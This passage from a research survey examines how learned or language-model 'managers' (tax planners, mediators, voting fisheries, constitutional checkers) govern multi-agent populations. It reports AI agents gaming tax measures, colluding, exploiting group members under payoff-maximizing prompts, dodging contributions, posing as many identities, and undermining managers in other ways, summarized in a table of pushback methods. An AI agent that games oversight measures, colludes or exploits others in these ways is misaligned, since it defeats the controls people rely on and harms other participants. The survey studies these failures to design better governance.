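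More strikingly, much exploitation survived in both conditions, even though the rules forced every exploited member out at the end of the term. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulation centers could attract new members, and those who had left often got the chance to return. Some centers wrote that they expected to recover their numbers. Losing members therefore deters exploitation only when a center has trouble replacing them.

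GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model than Luna, relied more on replacements. The researchers showed Sol the same 1,988 situations in which Luna had decided whom to exploit. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. In groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts no exploitation, the rates were 31.5% for Sol and 20.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly concerned turnover and replacement, while Luna's mostly concerned higher future fees. Sol's answers did not affect the runs, so they don't show how a population of Sol agents would develop. The prompt also told every agent to maximize its own payoff, so these rates don't indicate how either model would treat members without that instruction.

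### Leaving a good institution

Agents may also leave an institution because it makes them do their share. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven language-model agents chose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Both groups played a public goods game, but only one let members pay to reward or punish each other. In the earlier experiment with people that inspired this design, 92.9% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions.

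Three of the models, including GPT-4o, chose that group at least 97% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time, and 69% of its contributions were a quarter of its tokens or less. These models are old, but any agent that thinks like o1-mini could avoid its obligations if it had the option to leave.

Choosing the group with sanctions did not guarantee a good result either. With its reasoning set to high, o3-mini chose that group 70% of the time but earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

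### Laws that agents write for themselves

Agents that can't leave might try to govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The fish that remain after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Agents can propose laws that limit catches, impose penalties, transfer resources or expel members. A program tests each proposed law on a copy of the current situation, and the agents see its immediate effects before they vote.

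The experiment used eight models, with five runs each per condition. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelled agents did not count as starved.

| Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.035 before correction for six comparisons and 0.211 after. The result also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

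The lake's sustainable catch of 28 could feed four agents. The agents often proposed expelling members but almost never agreed to it. Across all three environments, 16.9% of proposals would have expelled someone at once. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

The evidence only partly supports the paper's treatment of the vote as the main obstacle to survival. When scarcity was most severe, 91 of the 118 proposals for immediate expulsion would have removed two or more members, although removing one would have been enough while the lake was full. Voters had good reason to reject many of these. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion law took effect, but the success rate was still only 15%.

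Two other changes each raised success to 27.5%. The first let the models reason at greater length, and all 11 successes involved a smaller group. The second gave the community a reserve of 100 units at the start, and 10 of the 11 successes kept all five members. The reserve largely removed the dilemma, since 100 units can cover a shortfall of 7 per round for 14 rounds.

Support for an expulsion depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a separate test, agents voted on versions of a law from one of the runs. When the ballot named a member who would have to leave immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favor. When the law would expel someone only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect, 54.7% were. Two thirds of the voters who saw the law's summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most voters understood what the law did. Delay raised support more than anonymity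 did. In a follow-up, when the ballot gave only the number of members who would have to leave immediately, 15% of votes were in favor.

The prompt had an even larger effect on whether agents approved their own removal. Under severe scarcity, they did so 34% of the time, but a note about duty to the community raised this to 91% and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A vote by such agents is therefore weak evidence of consent, because whoever writes their prompts can largely determine the result.

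In this experiment, the group can expel a member, but members gain nothing by threatening to leave because the lake is the only source of food. Agents outvoted on a law have to accept it, so they depend on limits to what the majority may decide.

### Rules about making rules

King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, observes that people who design rules are self-interested agents too, and therefore need rules of their own. Some of these rules limit what a law may contain. For example, a national law that makes companies store communications data has to fit a European Union directive, and both have to respect the right to private life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A government can break such limits, but it then risks a fine or a court ruling that annuls the law. Other rules, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, determine what counts as changing the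 law. A text that skips the required vote never becomes law, so a court does not need to annul it.

King expressed both kinds of limit in formal logic. For limits on content, his software checks whether concrete rules violate more abstract ones and finds the smallest changes that would fix any violations. This could be useful when a manager rewrites its rules too often for people to review every version.

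The fishery had its own higher rules, which the agents could not amend. No law could create resources, push the treasury below zero, remove the last agent or set a catch limit so low that an agent would starve. The protection against starvation was narrow, because a law could still expel that agent. In the version where one agent ruled alone, no law could remove that ruler.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a constitution for buildings run by many AI agents. It would bind every agent, whoever built it, and control how lower rules, such as tariffs and comfort settings, can change. Amending the constitution would be harder than changing those rules. A separate checker, based on a continuously updated simulation of the building, would review the agents' commands before they reached the physical equipment and block any that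 broke the constitution. A fine would not guarantee compliance in this way, because an agent could choose to break the rule and pay.

The proposal is untested. The checker also needs oversight, because its simulation may be wrong. Ghoroghi asks who audits the checker and what agents can do when it blocks a legitimate command.

Higher rules can also make it safer to join a group. In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, when a center's term lasts five rounds, the threat to leave deters exploitation in groups of up to 7 members. Shortening the term to one round raises that limit to 16, while halving the amount a center can take from each member raises it from 7 to 10. Neither rule would help if centers could repeal it.

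### Where a manager has authority

All these arrangements assume that someone can set rules for every agent involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, examine what happens when agents belong to different organizations. They distinguish three situations:

- **One organization runs every agent**, as in a company's internal claims system. It can impose a manager on all of them without asking anyone.
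- **Several organizations share a framework**, which they negotiate or accept as a platform's terms. Pricing agents in an online marketplace are an example. A manager here has only the powers that the framework grants, such as setting quotas or pausing trade, and can't inspect a participant's agents unless the terms require it.
- **Agents meet in the open**, for instance when a personal assistant deals with unknown services on the web. Nobody has the standing to set rules for everyone or to shut an agent down, and standards bind only those who adopt them.

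The AI Economist's planner could tax every agent because the researchers ran the whole economy. A company that tried to tax other companies' agents would need those companies' agreement or the backing of a law. The companies that would pay the most may not agree, and in an open environment they can stay away. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues warn that voluntary restraint fails because organizations that limit their agents' use lose out to those that don't. A catch limit like those in the fishery would then protect the resource only if it also bound the agents that hadn't voted for it.

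Open environments also weaken the threat to leave. In the simulations of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, agents had permanent identities, so a member could remember which center had exploited it. Where new identities are easy to create, an exploitative center or an agent that has cheated its group can start again under another name. One owner can also pose as many separate agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. In a fishery with five members, an owner who controlled three of them could pass any law that the fixed rules allowed, including one that expelled the other two.

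## How the cases compare

The table compares thirteen of the managers described so far. Its last four columns give the results of the four autonomy tests.

| System and lever | What the manager observes | How it is trained | Agents | Own goals | All actions | Can decline | Undistorted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist: tax rates | coins, materials, trades, past incomes | alongside the agents, more slowly | 4 or 10 learners | yes | yes | no | yes |
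| LLM Economist: tax rates | summaries of incomes and utilities | in its prompt, from past results | 100 language-model workers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One-step-ahead manager: rewards and fines | moves and policy parameters | through the agents' next learning step | 2 or 10 learners | yes | yes | no | yes |
| MetaGrad: payments or taxes | the game and policy parameters | through the agents' completed updates | 2 to 10 learners | yes | yes | payments only | yes |
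| Coin Game contracts: payments | every move, and agents' values in training | in turns with the agents | 2 learners | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| M3RL: goals and bonuses | refusals, actions, results | on changing teams | 4 or 8 workers, mostly following fixed rules | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Constrained mediator: members' moves | members' observations, and everyone's rewards in training | alongside the agents | 2 to 25 learners | yes | not while committed | yes | yes |
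| One-link manager: network links | the whole network | on simulated copiers | 10 or 20 copiers | yes | yes | no | unclear |
| Link planner: recommended links | the network and latest choices | on bots fitted to people | 16 people | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Common-pool manager: shares | the pool and what players return | on imitations of people | 4 people | yes | not while excluded | no | yes |
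| Vote-winning manager: shares of a fund | starting coins and contributions | on imitations that vote | 4 people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Constitutional Evolution: written rules | scores of finished games | search by a language model | 6 language-model agents | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| Persuasion manager: messages | average disposition and exposure | no training; a fixed rule picks messages | 80 equations | unclear | yes | no | only with a filter |

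Some managers faced fewer independent decision makers than agents, because the agents shared a model. The AI Economist's workers all use one neural network, and so do MetaGrad's agents in Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build. The language-model workers and grid-world agents are copies of one model. In their work on mediators, Ivanov and colleagues gave each agent its own network because they think sharing one can hide a conflict of interest. If one agent learns to exploit the others, the others learn to exploit it in the same way. A manager that succeeds with copies may do worse with a mixed population.

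### What the managers share

Every manager in the table pursues an objective that comes from outside the population. Even the vote-winning manager seeks votes only because its designers set that objective. Whoever writes the objective therefore has a power that none of the four tests detects. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a larger version of their system to increase inequality and use the AI's results to disguise this. Karten and colleagues warn of tax policies that favor selected groups.

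The managers also have to anticipate how agents will adapt. The AI Economist's agents practice under random taxes before the manager starts to optimize. Managers meant for people practice on bots or imitations of people, whose reactions come from recorded games. In the Coin Game, the manager has less to predict, because the contracts are designed to make the recommended move best for each agent whatever the other does.

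Many of the managers that train alongside their agents change more slowly than the agents do, but two don't. Baumann and colleagues used the same learning step for both layers, and MetaGrad adjusts its payments after every update by the agents. Yang and colleagues say that waiting until the agents settle would be ideal but takes too much experience to be practical. Both methods can update as often as the agents because they calculate how a payment changes the agents' learning.

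Learning slowly makes a manager's training more stable, and the manager can still act quickly once it has found a good policy. If it acts slowly, agents have time to change their behavior before it responds. The one-link manager acted too slowly when every agent could copy a neighbor at each step, and Itkin's regulator acted on outdated reports.

### Refusal, cost and access

The option to decline limits the damage from a manager's mistakes. When McAleer and colleagues gave their mediator incorrect information about what diners liked, the diners stopped delegating, and welfare fell only to about its level without a mediator. Taxpayers can't opt out when a tax authority misjudges them. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator also has a safe fallback, because it can always satisfy its two constraints by playing exactly as the agents would have played themselves. Neither safeguard works if the mediator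 makes declining worse than having no mediator.

Penalties for intervening also restrain a manager. MetaGrad, M3RL and the Coin Game contracts all count payments against the manager's objective. Tax revenue, however, goes back to the agents, and most managers that use links, rules or messages face no penalty for using them. Without a penalty, a manager has no reason to intervene sparingly. Chen and Heydari's limit of one link per step partly substitutes for one.

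With unlimited money, a manager could end any social dilemma. Baumann and colleagues point out that it could pay each agent the sum of what all the others earn. Each agent's income would then equal the group's total, so no agent could gain at the group's expense. With n agents, the manager's bill is:

(n − 1) × everything the agents earn

For two agents who earn 3 each by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, this comes to 6 per round, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises cost 2. For ten such agents, it comes to 270. In the Coin Game, the scheme would cost 100% of what the two agents earn from coins. The learned contracts cost a little over 30%, so the main benefit of learning here is lower payments.

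Managers also differ in what they need to know about the agents. The managers for people and M3RL's manager observe only behavior. The LLM Economist's manager also observes how utility varies across workers, which a real tax authority could not observe directly. The mediator and the Coin Game contracts need the agents' rewards or values during training but not afterward. The one-step-ahead manager and MetaGrad use the agents' policy parameters for as long as they keep learning.

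Yang and colleagues suggest replacing this access with models that imitate the agents' behavior. Baumann and colleagues want designers to make agents' intentions as transparent as possible, but owners may have good reason to refuse, since a manager that knows their agents' intentions could pay those agents less. It also matters whether the manager knows things the agents don't. Ivanov and colleagues let their mediator see only what its members see, and note that extra information would give agents another reason to commit to it.

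A manager can sometimes adapt to individuals without seeing what distinguishes them. The AI Economist doesn't observe skill and charges everyone the same tax rates, but when there are few agents, a tax bracket may apply to only one of them. On maps divided by water, the learned rates depended on which agents started on the side with both materials. Rates on incomes from 204 to 510 coins were lower than rates on incomes up to 84 coins when the two most skilled builders started there, and higher when they didn't.

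### How agents push back

Agents have undermined managers in five ways, and some of these require no plan:

| Response | Example | Levers most exposed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the measure | workers shift income between tax years | taxes, fines, payments based on inferred costs | rates that never fall as income rises; training against agents that game |
| Colluding | firms divide a market; two workers keep electing each other | bans, votes, promises that depend on joint moves | detection with real penalties; limits on what a majority may decide |
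| Copying defectors | agents imitate a better-paid neighbor | network links, shares of a pool | payoffs that favor cooperation; quick changes to links |
| Leaving | members quit a center; agents stop committing | mediators, contracts, recommended links | making it worthwhile to stay |
| Ignoring | firms disregard a vague ban; agents resist a message | written rules, messages | precise rules; real consequences |

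Agents can game a manager when what it measures differs from what it is meant to achieve. This can also happen with managers that are not learned. In Zheng and colleagues' 2020 experiments, agents shifted income between years under the Saez taxes as well as the learned ones, because both had lower rates on top incomes.

Collusion can defeat a scheme that guards only against agents acting alone. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example of two servers, the users could agree to both choose the fast server, collect the 10 promised to the first user and split it. They gain if the 10 is worth more to them than using the slow server as well. Ivanov and colleagues left protection against colluding groups to future work, because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each additional agent.

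Copying can spread defection even if no agent intends to resist. This is a particular risk in markets for AI agents, where users can quickly switch to whichever model earns them the most.

Agents can put pressure on a manager by leaving only if the manager loses something when they go. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore conclude that having several competing centers is not enough to hold those centers accountable.

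Agents are more likely to leave when they can refuse a lever, and they have more reason to game it when it is compulsory. For example, a diner who dislikes the mediator's choices can book a table without it, but a worker who dislikes a tax has to look for a way to avoid it. Contracts carry both risks, since a worker can turn down an offer or hold out for a better one.

### Results with newcomers

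A manager in the real world would have to deal with agents that had no part in its training. Six systems in the table were tested with such agents. The Coin Game contracts were tested with new learners, and M3RL's manager with new workers that replaced old ones. The AI Economist's taxes, the link planner, the common-pool manager and the vote-winning manager were tested with people who had not contributed to the training data. Constitutional Evolution's best rules were tested in new games, but with the same model and environment.

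The results are encouraging but uneven. The link planner and the common-pool manager clearly outperformed their rivals. The vote-winning manager only modestly outperformed its closest rival. On the objective they were trained for, the AI Economist's taxes did no better than the Saez taxes. The Coin Game contracts needed extra payments on the smaller grid.

In the AI Economist's test with people, the screen told participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax period. This made the test less like real deployment, because participants didn't have to work out that part of their response to the tax. Zheng and colleagues added the aid because it made results less variable. They also found that tax policies with more randomness carried over less well to people, although randomness had helped the simulated agents learn to respond to many tax rates. A manager that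 explores well in training may therefore not be the best one to deploy.

The four managers tested on people had fixed policies during play, although people could adapt to them. The experiments therefore did not include the hardest part of the nested problem, in which both layers learn at once. Balaguer and colleagues came closest to this by retraining their manager between groups of people.

### What each lever protects and gives up

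Taxes, payments, mediators, links and shares of a resource all leave agents' own goals in place, but for software agents this test depends partly on how we describe the system. A learning agent maximizes a number, and adding a payment to that number can have the same effect as rewriting the goal. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent's preferences are just its reward function, which includes the manager's incentives. On that view, the agent has no fixed goal for the manager to leave alone.

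Ivanov and colleagues' paper on mediators suggests a useful distinction between paying agents and rewriting their goals. If the extra reward is a payment from a third party, it makes sense to look for the smallest payment that works, which methods for rewriting goals don't do. Another way to tell the two apart is to switch the manager off. When Baumann and colleagues did this, their agents went back to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so they still had their original goal.

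Written rules are harder to classify because they can appeal to agents' existing goals or replace them. The best grid-world rulebook in Niranjani and colleagues' comparison includes a "Survival Focus" rule, which describes contributing a lot as the safest way to survive and so appeals to an interest agents already have. In the public goods game, by contrast, players who follow the rule to contribute 10 tokens give up income.

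A mediator fails the test on actions by design, since it has to make agents' moves for them, but it can secure cooperation without a budget and still let agents decline. Under a tax, agents control every move but can't refuse to pay. Which one an agent would prefer depends on whether it cares more about controlling its own moves or being able to decline.

Whether agents can refuse a manager's intervention often depends more on the designers' choices than on what the manager controls. Chen and Heydari's manager imposes changes to the network, while McKee and colleagues' planner only recommends them. A common pool is harder to make optional, because a player who refuses the manager's share has no other source of resources.

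Messages don't change agents' moves or payoffs, but they may fail the test on information even if every claim in them is true. Changes to the links between agents can also fail this test when agents learn only from their neighbors.

Payments without fines and contracts with limited liability protect all four kinds of autonomy. They require a budget and a way to observe actions or results, and they don't guarantee agents a fair share of the gains. The vote-winning manager also protects all four kinds, but only because players own their coins before it acts and can keep them.
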